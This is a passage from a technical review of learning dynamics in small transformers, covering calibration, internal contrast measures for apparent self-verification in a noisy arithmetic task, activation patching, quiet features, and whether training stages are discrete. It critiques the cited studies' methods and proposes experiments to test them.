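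Results on other tasks were less uniform. Early checkpoints did extremely badly when they had to produce facts. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, calibration kept improving although accuracy barely improved. The error rose again at the last checkpoint, which may be a sign of overfitting, but there were no later checkpoints to test this.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) is closer to the arithmetic experiment because its training text comes from artificial grammars with known rules. The calibration error fell during training, whether or not the text included information about its source. These results make it less likely that the model is strongly overconfident in Phase 1, but they don't rule out overconfidence of a few percentage points, which would be enough for entropy to rise while the loss falls.

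*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend in image classification and multiple-choice question answering. Across eight models, later training or fine-tuning improved accuracy only slightly but made calibration much worse. The paper proposes using predictions from an early version of the model to keep the later version from becoming too confident.

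Berta and colleagues show why the timing can vary. They tracked the two parts of the loss, calibration error and refinement error, while training a ResNet-18 image classifier, and found that they reached their minimums at different times. The checkpoint with the lowest total loss therefore had neither the lowest calibration error nor the lowest refinement error. They recommend choosing the checkpoint with the lowest refinement error and then correcting its confidence with temperature scaling.

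The difference between these studies may have to do with repeated data. A model trained repeatedly on the same examples can become more confident about them than its accuracy on new examples justifies. The arithmetic model trains only on new chains for about the first 3,900 steps, so overconfidence during that time would need another cause. Later in the run, it could also start to memorize chains.

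The model also writes a step before it answers, which may affect its calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that ordinary training on text produces calibrated answers when the model can predict its likely answers in advance. Written reasoning can break this condition, because the model may not be able to predict its answer until the reasoning is finished. In the arithmetic chains, the relevant probabilities come after the step, so this argument doesn't directly imply an error at the answer token. It does suggest measuring calibration separately before and after the written reasoning.

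## What changes inside the network

Loss and entropy describe only the network's output. To see what happens inside, Wang and colleagues compared the network's hidden states and attention scores on agreeing chains with those on conflicting chains, in which the prompt was correct but d was always wrong. If the network learns to tell the two kinds of chain apart, these values should start to differ between them.

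### Two measures of contrast

Hidden-state contrast uses the 128 numbers that the last layer produces at the answer position. The researchers pair each agreeing chain with a conflicting one, find the number with the largest absolute value in each, and average the size of the difference over n pairs:

hidden-state contrast = (1/n) Σᵢ | max|hᵢ⁺| − max|hᵢ⁻| |

where hᵢ⁺ contains the numbers for the agreeing chain and hᵢ⁻ those for the conflicting one. If the largest activation is 4.0 in the agreeing chain and 1.5 in the conflicting chain, the pair contributes 2.5. (The answer position is presumably the second arrow, where the network calculates the answer's probabilities. A difference that appeared only at the answer token itself would come too late to affect them.)

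Attention contrast compares the scores that determine where the last layer attends. These scores depend on the hidden states from the layer below and on a matrix of learned weights, W:

A = H W Hᵀ

H has one row for each token, and the entry of A in row j and column k determines how strongly token j draws on token k. The contrast is then

attention contrast = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖Aᵢ⁺ − Aᵢ⁻‖

The double bars stand for the operator norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The norm is zero only if the two sets of scores are identical.

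In the run with 1% prompt noise and 10% step noise, both contrasts rose sharply in the mixed phase and later declined, at about the same times as the prediction entropy changed. Hidden-state contrast rose and fell in the same way in a run with arithmetic modulo 83, dropping sharply during the transition from Phase 2 to Phase 3.

### The path of the hidden states

Wang and colleagues also plotted how the last layer's hidden states moved during training. These states have 128 dimensions, too many to plot directly, so the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, and projected the states onto those directions.

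The projected path changes direction at the phase boundaries. The researchers marked two turns in the run with equal noise, which went through Phases 0, 1 and 2. They marked only one in the run with 10% noise in the prompt and 1% in the step, which fits that run's single change from format following to stepwise reasoning.

The plots are weaker evidence than they look. The paper gives no rule for deciding what counts as a turn, and this kind of projection can produce smooth curves with turns even from a random walk. The hidden states also have to change whenever the network's answers change, so we can learn little about the cause from a turn at a phase boundary.

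### What the contrasts can miss or exaggerate

Hidden-state contrast depends only on the size of the largest activation. If conflict changed which of the 128 activations was largest but not the largest value, the contrast would be zero.

The contrast can also be high when the network doesn't distinguish the two kinds of chain. The largest activation varies from chain to chain, and this variation doesn't cancel out because the contrast uses absolute differences. If the largest activations in both groups are normally distributed with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1, the expected contrast is about 1.13. Comparing pairs of agreeing chains would show how much of the measured contrast comes from ordinary variation.

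Attention contrast has a similar problem, because the two chains contain different numbers, which alone will make their scores differ. It can also include differences that have no effect on attention, because softmax gives the same result when every score in a row rises by the same amount. If all ten scores at the second arrow rose by 5, the contrast would be about 16, but the attention weights would not change.

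These problems make the heights of the curves hard to interpret. The sharp rise and fall is more informative, but it doesn't necessarily reflect a check.

### Confidence as an explanation

Wang and colleagues interpret the contrasts as a sign of implicit self-verification, in which the network checks the step against the prompt and its answer becomes less certain when the two conflict.

The network must distinguish conflicting chains from agreeing ones in some way, since its answers to them differ so much in Phase 2. The last layer's hidden state determines the answer's probabilities, so a large difference in confidence requires a difference in that state. In the idealized stepwise, mixed and skip-step models from earlier, entropy differs between the two kinds of chain only in the mixed model. A measure that tracked only the network's confidence would therefore rise and fall in the same way.

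In larger models, the size of a hidden state can control confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) examines "entropy neurons" in the last layer, which add to the hidden state in directions that barely affect which token is chosen. This makes the hidden state larger, so the normalization that follows scales the whole state down, which brings the tokens' scores closer together and raises the entropy.

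*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested such neurons in GPT-2 Medium by ablating them (disabling them to see what changes). Ablating the three most important ones changed the entropy but had little effect on which tokens the model predicted. In versions of the model without normalization, ablating the same neurons hardly changed the loss.

If the arithmetic model has similar neurons, its largest activation could be higher on conflicting chains, where the model is least certain. The published curve doesn't show whether it is, because the formula takes the absolute value of the difference. Something must still check for a conflict between the prompt and the step and activate these neurons, but hidden-state contrast would then measure the result of that check instead of the check itself.

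Attention contrast is somewhat better evidence, because the scores depend on hidden states before the last layer. If the rise isn't a side effect of the different numbers in the chains, some information about the conflict must be present by the end of the second layer.

### A separate check or a joint calculation

Even if the network compares the prompt and the step, it may not have a separate mechanism for this. Two simple designs produce exactly the same answers. In the first, one part of the network compares the two expressions and produces a signal like the c in the mixed-mode formula (1 for agreement, 0 for conflict). This signal switches the step's answer on or off:

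score of number v = k × c × sᵥ

where sᵥ is 1 if the step implies v and 0 otherwise, and k is a large constant. In the second design, there is no such signal. Each number gets a high score only if both expressions support it:

score of number v = k × max(0, pᵥ + sᵥ − 1)

where pᵥ is 1 if the prompt implies v and 0 otherwise.

When the prompt and the step agree, both designs give a score of k to the shared answer and 0 to all other numbers. With k = 12, that answer has a probability of more than 99.9%. When they conflict, every score is 0 and all answers are equally likely. The second design could use one neuron per answer, and the arithmetic model has enough, with 512 neurons in each feedforward network for 97 answers. In a real network, the support would vary in strength, and the prompt's support might be too weak to produce an answer on its own.

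Only the first design has a separate check. In the second, the network becomes uncertain because no answer has enough support. The network's outputs can't show which design it uses. The two contrasts can't either, because both designs process agreeing chains differently from conflicting ones.

### An experiment that could decide

Wang and colleagues report no experiments in which they changed the network's internal state. Switching off a suspected check would not be enough alone, because setting c to 0 in the first design or disabling the neurons in the second would make the network uncertain on every chain.

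Activation patching avoids this problem. The experimenter runs the network on one text, saves an internal activation, and inserts it while the network processes another text. For the arithmetic model, the second text could be a conflicting chain from a Phase 2 checkpoint:

2 × 9 − 19 → 55 − 19 →

The activation should come from an agreeing chain with different numbers, such as

5 × 7 − 4 → 35 − 4 →

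The network's answer after the patch would show what the activation contains:

| Answer after the patch | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 36 | The activation carries a general signal of agreement, which lets the step's answer through |
| 31 | The activation carries the other chain's answer |
| 96 | The patch makes the prompt's answer available |
| Still an even spread | The activation does not control the uncertainty, or another part of the network does the same job |

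If the network answers 36, that would be strong evidence that a separate check causes the uncertainty. The reverse patch, from a conflicting chain into an agreeing one, should then make the network uncertain. Two controls would be to patch other parts of the same size and to patch in an activation from a second conflicting chain, which should change nothing.

The experiment would take little compute. The model has only six attention heads, so there are 63 possible combinations of heads to patch, and its three feedforward networks have 1,536 neurons in total.

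*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights. The models judged solutions to simple word problems, such as one containing the line 5 + 8 = 16 followed by the conclusion that Jane has 13 apples. Some attention heads, called "consistency heads", attended strongly when the digits of the calculated result and the final answer matched.

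If the solution contained the same wrong number in both places, the models usually missed the error. Qwen-2.5-1.5B was only 12% accurate on these problems. The researchers then replaced the activations of six consistency heads with activations from a text in which the model could detect the error, which greatly improved its accuracy. They used six randomly chosen heads as the control.

All the models could calculate the sums correctly, but they did so mostly in higher layers, after the middle layers had done the check. When the researchers added a hidden state from layer 22 of the Qwen model back into layer 1, the model detected far more of the repeated errors.

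This shows that a network can have a check that is largely separate from its arithmetic. But the consistency heads compare two numbers that are both in the text. In a conflicting arithmetic chain, the correct product never appears, so the small model can't find the conflict by matching digits.

Repeating the patch at several checkpoints would show when the mechanism develops, though an intervention can also fail early in training because the later layers can't yet use it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) decoded an answer from the hidden states of Pythia-1.4B and, when the model's output differed, shifted those states towards the decoded answer. This changed accuracy from 0.255 to 0.238 at training step 8,000 but raised it from 0.323 to 0.753 at step 143,000. The paper cautions that this doesn't show that the unmodified model uses the same direction in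 its hidden states.

### From uncertainty to written self-correction

Wang and colleagues call the internal uncertainty a cornerstone of abilities such as self-verification. Large language models sometimes write that a step is wrong and try again. The arithmetic model can't do this because it has no token for expressing doubt.

The contrasts also decline in the main run as the model learns to skip the step. If they do reflect a check, further training weakens it or makes it harder to detect, rather than making it more sophisticated.

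In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on a number puzzle using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. The model has to combine numbers such as 20, 14 and 40 to reach a target such as 28, and after each attempt it writes down whether the attempt works.

A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on hidden states) usually classified attempts as correct or incorrect with more than 90% accuracy. But when the researchers switched off the feedforward weights that best matched the probe, the model's top prediction for a correct attempt stayed the same and only became less certain. Attention heads mattered more. Switching off just three of the 576 heads made the model reject correct solutions in almost all of 300 test cases. Switching off other sets of heads could have the same effect,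 so Lee and colleagues do not claim to have found the whole mechanism.

The base model already had similar components before reinforcement learning. This is some evidence that ordinary training on text prepares a model for written self-correction. However, that text presumably includes many examples of people checking their work, so the model could have learned from these instead of from conflicting statements. In a larger reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1, the same kind of intervention mostly caused only a temporary error, after which the model wrote "Wait" and corrected itself, so its checking probably involves more than a few attention heads.

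A more direct test could be to add a "conflict" token to the arithmetic model, train checkpoints from each phase to write it after conflicting chains, and compare how quickly they learn. If the Phase 2 checkpoint learned fastest, its internal uncertainty probably helped.

### Features that form before the loss falls

In the arithmetic experiment, the internal measures change at about the same time as the answers. Internal changes can come much earlier, as when attention improved during a loss plateau. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in transformers trained on ten tasks, including binary addition and multiplication, searching and sorting graphs, and finding the part of a sequence with the largest sum.

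The experiments covered 18,544 models with different sizes, learning rates and amounts of computation. No model trained on the same data more than once, so delayed generalization after memorizing the examples can't explain the results. In six of the ten tasks, the lowest loss for a given amount of computation barely improved as computation increased over a wide range, then fell abruptly. The loss followed the same pattern within single training runs.

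The researchers then tested whether the models had learned intermediate results from standard algorithms, such as the carry in addition. They trained a linear probe for each layer and token position on 10,000 new examples and compared its performance with that of probes on untrained networks. Many intermediate results became readable before the loss fell, and Naidu and colleagues call these "quiet features".

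Binary addition shows why a useful feature may not lower the loss on its own. Each output bit depends on one bit from each number and on the carry, and it is 1 if an odd number of these three are 1. If the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a network that has only the other two can't predict the output better than chance. Learning the carry therefore doesn't lower the loss until the network also has both bits and can combine all three.

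To find out whether trained models use these features, the researchers removed them from the hidden states. A linear probe calculates w·x + b from a hidden state x, and a result of zero means that it considers both values of the feature equally likely. The smallest change to x that produces this result is

x* = x − [(w·x + b) / ‖w‖²] w

They inserted x* into the network and compared the drop in accuracy with the average drop from 32 removals of random directions:

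| Task and input size | Feature removed | Change in accuracy relative to a random direction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | −41.2 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Carry | −50.4 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | −75.1 |
| Addition, 16 bits | Bit from the first number | 0.00 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Bit from the first number | −92.7 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Bit from the first number | −6.40 |
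| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | −20.3 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Bit from the first number | −0.05 |
| Largest sum, 64 numbers | Whether the previous number is negative | −4.14 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Queue of points to visit | −43.6 |

Removing a single feature usually harmed performance, in some cases severely. The two results near zero show that a probe can find information that the network doesn't need or can get elsewhere. The extended version, *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), gives similar results for the loss. In 32-bit addition, removing the bit from the first number raised the loss from almost zero to 0.79, while removing a random direction left it below 0.0001.

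The addition models in these tests had already solved the task, as their near-zero losses show, so the ablations are good evidence that the finished models depend on the features. They don't show that the early features caused the later drop in loss. Many features became harder for the probes to read after the drop, although the probes still did better than on untrained networks. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the models may have switched to other representations. The arithmetic model's contrasts could have declined for a similar reason, so their decline doesn't prove that the network has lost its information about conflicts.

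The same method could test how the mixed mode begins. At each checkpoint of the arithmetic model, one could train a probe to read the product of a and b from the hidden states at the second arrow. If the probe succeeded during Phase 1, before the entropy rose, the product would be a quiet feature that a conflict check could build on. If it succeeded only in Phase 3, the network would probably have to detect conflicts from partial information about the product.

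## How far the pattern extends

In the arithmetic experiment, the network learns in stages, and during one of them its prediction entropy rises while its loss falls. Either pattern can occur without the other. For example, a network could go through several clear stages and become more certain in each.

### Deeper networks and other moduli

Wang and colleagues repeated the main run with five layers instead of three, keeping the noise at 1% in the prompt and 10% in the step. The five-layer network also used the written step before learning to skip it, but only briefly. Its non-flip rate fell sharply and returned to 1 between training steps 5,000 and 10,000. Its prediction entropy fell almost steadily, without the rise seen in the three-layer network.

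A five-layer network trained on arithmetic modulo 113 again showed the rise in prediction entropy and all four phases, and its hidden-state contrast changed along with the phases. Changing the modulus to 83 or putting parentheses around the product made little difference to the three-layer network.

| Layers | Modulus | Prompt | Pairs of a and b to multiply | Prediction entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
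| 3 | 97 | a × b − c | 9,409 | Rises, then falls |
| 3 | 97 | (a × b) − c | 9,409 | Rises, then falls |
| 3 | 83 | a × b − c | 6,889 | Rises, then falls |
| 5 | 97 | a × b − c | 9,409 | Falls almost steadily |
| 5 | 113 | a × b − c | 12,769 | Rises, then falls |

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to capacity. In their account, a larger network reaches the skip-step rule sooner, and a harder task slows it down enough for the middle phases to show. This is plausible, but they report no three-layer run with modulus 113 for comparison. Each row also seems to describe a single run, and random seeds alone changed the phases in their earlier experiment. The two extra layers added about 400,000 weights, so separating the effect of depth from that of size would require a wider three-layer network. Depth itself could matter, because a deeper network has more layers left to use the product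 after computing it.

The five-layer network may have entered the mixed mode even though its entropy fell steadily. At these noise levels, a calibrated stepwise model's average entropy falls when it enters that mode, so the rise in the three-layer network's entropy needs an extra cause.

One possible cause of the rise in entropy is mistakes in the steps that the model writes itself, and this fits the variations fairly well. If a five-layer network learns to multiply sooner, it would make few mistakes by the time it can detect a conflict, and its average entropy would keep falling. With modulus 113, it has about a third more products to learn, which could bring back both the mistakes and the rise. Accuracy curves for d in the two five-layer runs would test this explanation. The divergence from uniform on conflicting chains, if measured more often than every 1,000 steps, would show whether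 the modulus-97 network went through the mixed mode.

### Stages in other tasks

Researchers have found learning stages in tasks that have little to do with noisy arithmetic. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trains networks to combine two facts without writing down the intermediate result. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) studies how attention heads learn which earlier tokens matter. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) uses sequences from random processes, and *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary text.

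| Study | Main model | Stages | Basis for the stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | GPT-2 with 8 layers | Memorizing, combining familiar facts, combining less familiar facts | Accuracy on different kinds of question |
| Yüksel and colleagues | Transformer with 1 layer | Using the most important earlier tokens, then the next most important, and so on | Loss, attention patterns and KL divergence from simpler predictors |
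| Gibson and colleagues | Transformer with 2 layers | Up to four prediction methods, depending on the data | Loss and KL divergence from four ideal predictors |
| Hoogland and colleagues | Transformer with 2 layers and no feedforward networks | Word pairs, longer phrases, copying from context | Geometry of the loss around the current weights |

None of the four studies defines its stages by prediction entropy. They are evidence for staged learning, but we can only infer how entropy would likely change during those stages.

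### Combining two facts

Each fact in Ye and colleagues' task links two entities through a relation. For example, one fact might be that Ana's mother is Bea, and another that Bea's employer is Coop. Given "Ana, mother, employer", the network has to answer "Coop" without first outputting "Bea", which resembles skip-step reasoning in the arithmetic task.

The training data contained two groups of facts. Facts in the first group appeared both alone and as parts of two-step questions, while those in the second group appeared only alone. The network first memorized its training data, then learned to answer new questions that combined two facts from the first group. Later, and more slowly, it learned to answer questions that began with a fact from the second group and ended with one from the first. It never learned to answer questions that ended with a fact from the second group.

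To find out why, the researchers excluded certain facts from the second position in all training questions. The network then failed on new questions with these facts in that position, even though it had seen them in the first position. Facts that appeared more often in the second position also became usable there sooner. The apparent single stage in average accuracy is therefore at least partly a collection of separate improvements at different times.

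Ye and colleagues also looked for the intermediate entity (Bea, in the example) inside the network. During the memorization stage, they could already read it from a middle layer in 92.1% of cases for facts in the first group. They then tested whether the network could reuse that layer's activation in another question. If we insert the activation for Bea into a question about the city where Dan's boss lives, a network that can reuse it would answer with Bea's city. This almost never worked during memorization, so, as with the carry in binary addition, the information was present before the network could make full use of it. It worked only in the later stages, when activations for the same entity had become similar enough across questions for the second half of the computation to treat them alike.

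The second stage occurred even without training on single facts, but it began much earlier with that training.

Prediction entropy has little room to rise on the training questions after the first stage, because the network has memorized their answers. On new questions, entropy could rise or fall, because a network that has only memorized may be confidently wrong or very unsure. A measurement like the one in the arithmetic experiment would therefore need new questions.

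### Adding one source of information at a time

Yüksel and colleagues generated sequences in which each token depends on the twelve before it. They divided these twelve positions into three groups of four, and drew the next token from

softmax(A₁m₁ + A₂m₂ + A₃m₃)

where mₖ is the average of the tokens in group k, with each token written as a list of zeros and a single 1. The matrix Aₖ determines how group k affects the probabilities, and its size determines how much. The four most recent tokens had the largest effect.

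The network had three attention heads, enough for one per group, but at first all three attended mainly to the most recent four tokens. One head then moved to the second group while the other two stayed, and eventually each head attended to a different group. Yüksel and colleagues call this a transition from competition to cooperation.

They tracked the network's predictions with a method similar to the one in the arithmetic experiment. They trained other networks that could see only the last four, eight or twelve tokens, and calculated the KL divergence between these networks' predictions and the full network's. The full network's predictions first came close to those of the four-token network, then the eight-token network, and finally the twelve-token network. Each time, the full network learned where to attend at the same time as it learned what to do with those tokens.

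The number of stages depended on how unequal the groups were. When each group had 1.5 times the effect of the next, there were three clear stages. At 1.3 times, the stages remained but overlapped. When all groups had the same effect, the network learned one first and then the other two together. The network also reached fewer stages with smaller training sets.

When all attention weights started at exactly zero, the three heads were identical and received identical updates, so the network learned the first group and then got no further. Small random differences between the heads were enough to avoid this. In a simplified version of the task, Yüksel and colleagues prove that nearly identical heads move together towards the most important group, and show how one of them can then diverge from the others. The equal-noise arithmetic network may have stayed in the mixed mode for a similar reason,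 stuck at a point that a small perturbation would have let it leave, but no one has tested this.

These stages would probably lower prediction entropy. A network that makes the best possible use of the last four tokens is calibrated, and so is one that makes the best possible use of the last eight. As a network moves from the first stage to the second, its average entropy on the training distribution falls along with its loss. Staged learning alone therefore gives no reason to expect the rise in entropy in the arithmetic experiment.

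Gibson and colleagues' task shows the same effect in a small example. Their sequences come from Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The network can predict the next state from how often each state has occurred so far, or from what has usually followed the current state. Suppose it has seen

A B A C A B A

From the frequencies alone, it would give A a probability of 4/7, B 2/7 and C 1/7, which has an entropy of 0.96 nats. But A has been followed by B twice and by C once. A prediction from these pairs gives B 2/3 and C 1/3, with an entropy of 0.64. (The ideal predictors also allow for how short the sequence is.)

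Each chain in the experiment had ten states, and the training data came from a fixed set of K chains. The network could therefore also memorize the chains and use the sequence to identify which one had generated it. This method too can use single states or pairs, which makes four methods in all. The loss flattened near the values some of these methods would produce. To identify the method in use, Gibson and colleagues calculated the KL divergence of the network's predictions from those of each ideal predictor.

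Every network began with the frequencies of single states. What followed depended on K:

| Number of training chains | Later stages |
|---|---|
| Small | Memorizes the chains, recognizing them first by single states and gradually by pairs |
| Intermediate | Suddenly learns to predict from pairs in any chain, then memorizes the training chains |
| Large | Suddenly learns to predict from pairs in any chain, and continues to do so |

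With an intermediate number of chains, a network could thus generalize first and memorize later, the reverse of the order in the two-fact task. The general method lasted longer as K approached the upper limit of this range, K*. Its duration grew roughly in proportion to 1/(K* − K)², so halving the distance to K* made it last about four times as long. Gibson and colleagues suggest that above K* the network can no longer store and retrieve individual chains reliably.

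They measure a kind of entropy that describes attention, the effective number of positions that a layer attends to. This number is high when attention is spread over the whole sequence of 256 states and low when it is concentrated on a few. In the first layer, it dropped when the network began to use pairs. The drop shows a change in where the network gets its information, which is separate from how certain the network is about the next state.

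### The entropy of hidden representations

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes an "entropy-seeking" phase during which the training loss keeps falling. The similar terminology is even more likely to mislead here, because this entropy is a property of the hidden states rather than the predictions.

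Li and colleagues ran 15,000 text sequences through checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia language models and collected the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each sequence. They then calculated what share of the variation in these states lies along each of its main directions. If pᵢ is the share along direction i, the effective rank is

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective rank is 4 when four directions each account for a quarter of the variation, but about 1.2 when one accounts for 97% and the other three for 1% each.

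The effective rank fell quickly at the beginning of training, while the learning rate was still increasing. In the second phase, called "entropy-seeking", it grew to two or three times its previous value. In the third phase, called "compression-seeking", the variation became concentrated in fewer directions again. The same sequence appeared in models of different sizes from both families, although OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training.

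Effective rank and prediction entropy can move in opposite directions. If the arithmetic network becomes certain of every answer, its prediction entropy is zero, but its hidden states must differ enough to produce 97 different answers, so they may be widely spread. If it gives every answer the same probability after every chain, its prediction entropy is at the maximum, and all its hidden states could be identical. In the mixed mode, the network gives almost the same output for all conflicting chains, so the effective rank for these chains might well fall while their prediction entropy rises.

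The expansion coincided with a change in what the language models had learned. Li and colleagues compared the probabilities Pythia gave to answers with those from a simple n-gram model, which is based on how often sequences of words occur in the training data. Agreement between the two rose during the expansion and peaked towards its end. Accuracy on the trivia questions of TriviaQA rose mostly during the compression that followed, while accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both phases. The researchers suggest that the models learn short phrases first and longer-range connections later, but call their findings primarily correlational.

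They also reproduced the three phases in a very small linear model, and found that two conditions were necessary. Some output classes had to be more common than others, and the hidden states had to have fewer dimensions than there were classes. When either condition was missing, the spread grew and then levelled off. The arithmetic network meets neither condition at the answer token, because all 97 numbers are equally common and its hidden states have 128 dimensions. This mechanism is therefore unlikely to cause the network's rise in prediction entropy.

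The effective rank also changed after pretraining. It rose when a Llama-based model learned from example answers and from human preferences, and fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. With 16 attempts at each problem, the model solved more mathematics competition problems after 2,400 steps of this reinforcement learning than before it, but with 256 attempts it solved fewer. This suggests that its attempts had become less varied as its representations contracted, though variety among attempts at whole problems is again different from uncertainty in predicting one token.

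### Are the phases discrete?

Calling these periods phases suggests that a network is in one state, then changes quickly to another. Hoogland and colleagues have the most developed method for finding such boundaries. They trained a language model with about 3 million weights and divided its training into five stages:

| Training steps | Change in loss (nats) | Change in learning coefficient | What the model learned |
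|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | To use positions, and common phrases of three and four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | To attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | To find earlier occurrences of the current token and predict what followed them |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

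At the end of the first stage, the model's predictions were only about 0.3 nats worse than the best possible predictions from pairs of neighbouring tokens. The general pair method in Gibson and colleagues' experiment also relies on induction heads, the attention heads that form in the fourth stage.

The boundaries come from the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights. Around a minimum of the loss, the volume of nearby weights that keep the loss within ε of that minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ for small ε, where λ is the learning coefficient. For a single weight w, if the loss rises as w² around the minimum, weights between −√ε and √ε keep it within ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss rises as w⁴, the region is wider and λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A low coefficient thus means that many different settings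 of the weights give nearly the same loss, and we can also read it as low complexity.

The idea comes from a theory of Bayesian learning. With n training samples, the theory favours the solution with the lowest value of approximately

n × loss + λ ln n

As in the compression account of simplicity bias, more data can make a more complex solution preferable. If a solution has a loss 0.01 nats lower than another but a coefficient 10 higher, it becomes the better choice at about 9,100 samples. The preferred solution then changes suddenly, although only the amount of data has changed. Hoogland and colleagues therefore treat the places where the coefficient levels off between periods of change as boundaries.

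The theory describes Bayesian inference, but the network is trained by gradient descent, and the researchers say the connection between the two is still unclear. The coefficient is defined only at a minimum, and a network in training is usually not at one, so they estimate it for the current weights by sampling nearby ones. They also smooth the curve before looking for plateaus, and the spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely they can place a boundary. Still, runs with other random seeds produced similar stages, and most stages coincided with changes in behaviour that they measured separately. They describe the stages as approximate and do not claim that other transformers develop in the same way.

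A simpler explanation of the same data is that several parts of the network improve along S-shaped curves, and that some parts are useful only once others work. Such a curve needs nothing more than two parts that depend on each other. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and its output uv should be 1. With the loss ½(1 − uv)², gradient descent in very small steps changes the weights at the rates

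du/dt = v(1 − uv)
dv/dt = u(1 − uv)

Each weight learns at a speed proportional to the other. If both start at the same small value, their product s follows

ds/dt = 2s(1 − s)

which is the equation for an S-shaped curve. A model with just one weight u and the loss ½(1 − u)² has no such delay. With all weights starting at 0.01, the losses are:

| Time | One weight | Two weights multiplied |
|---|---|---|
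| 0 | 0.490 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.495 |
| 4 | 0.0002 | 0.297 |
| 6 | 0.000003 | 0.002 |

The second model's product grows smoothly throughout, even though the model seems to make no progress for a third of the time and then learns quickly. There is no particular moment at which it enters a new phase.

This account fits the language model well. Without positional information, the model can't easily identify which tokens came just before the current one, so predicting from token pairs is nearly the best it can do. When Hoogland and colleagues set the positional information to zero, this had no effect on the loss in the first stage and a growing effect from the second stage onward. Common phrases and previous-token attention depend on this information, and induction heads depend on previous-token attention. Some development also crosses stage boundaries. The heads that later form the induction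 mechanism began to work together in the second stage, before their attention visibly changed, and previous-token attention grew through the third and fourth stages.

How sudden a stage looks also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. The first stage takes up less than 2% of the training steps, but about 63% of the axis if we plot steps from 1 to 50,000 on a logarithmic scale. The last stage takes up 66% of the steps, but only about 10% of the logarithmic axis.

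The two accounts are compatible, since a change in an important component should also affect the geometry of the loss. The learning coefficient is useful in practice because researchers can use it without knowing which component to look for. In the third stage, the coefficient fell while the model improved. The S-curve account makes no prediction about this, and Hoogland and colleagues say that existing theories don't explain it either.

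Interventions would be more informative than better boundaries between stages. If we gave an untrained model working previous-token heads and its induction heads then formed much sooner, that would support the explanation that some components depend on others. In experiments of this kind, Gopalani and Hu removed a loss plateau by transferring attention patterns. For now, the stages of the language model are best understood as a sequence of overlapping changes. This may not hold for every task, because Gibson and colleagues found both a gradual and an abrupt change of method in the same kind of network.

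### A transition in a Shakespeare model

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) claim to have found a sudden reorganization that the loss curve doesn't show. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, using five random seeds. At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters, split them into words, and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

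Early outputs consisted mostly of single letters and repeated fragments such as "th". Later, words such as "you", "the" and "and" became common, and the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The number of different incorrect words peaked near epoch 250 and then collapsed. Hong and Hong place the transition at epochs 230 to 250. (They use "epoch" and "step" interchangeably. After 250 full passes through the text, the output of such a model should be much better than this, so the unit is probably a single training step.)

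The change from fragments to words is credible. It appeared in all five seeds, and Chang, Tu and Bergen found short repetitive phrases early in five training runs on English text (*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*). The evidence that this change is a phase transition is much weaker.

Hong and Hong interpret their results as the emergence of order in the model's use of words, mainly because of how evenly the correct words are distributed. They divided the output into windows of 21 words, counted the correct and incorrect words in each, and calculated the index of dispersion, which is the variance of the counts divided by their mean. The index is 1 for a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant rate. The index for correct words started near 1 and ended well below it, while the index for incorrect words did the reverse.

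But a window of 21 words can't contain more than 21 correct ones, and this limit alone produces the pattern. Suppose that each word is correct with probability p, independently of all the others. The number of correct words then has a mean of 21p and a variance of 21p(1 − p), so the index of dispersion is 1 − p. For incorrect words it is p. Hong and Hong's other main measure, the KL divergence from a fitted Poisson distribution, changes in the same way:

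| Share of correct words | Dispersion, correct | Dispersion, incorrect | KL from Poisson, correct (nats) | KL from Poisson, incorrect (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

Words with no order would thus reproduce the reported reversal once most of them were correct. All four measures depend on the share of correct words, so they don't confirm each other, although the paper suggests they do.

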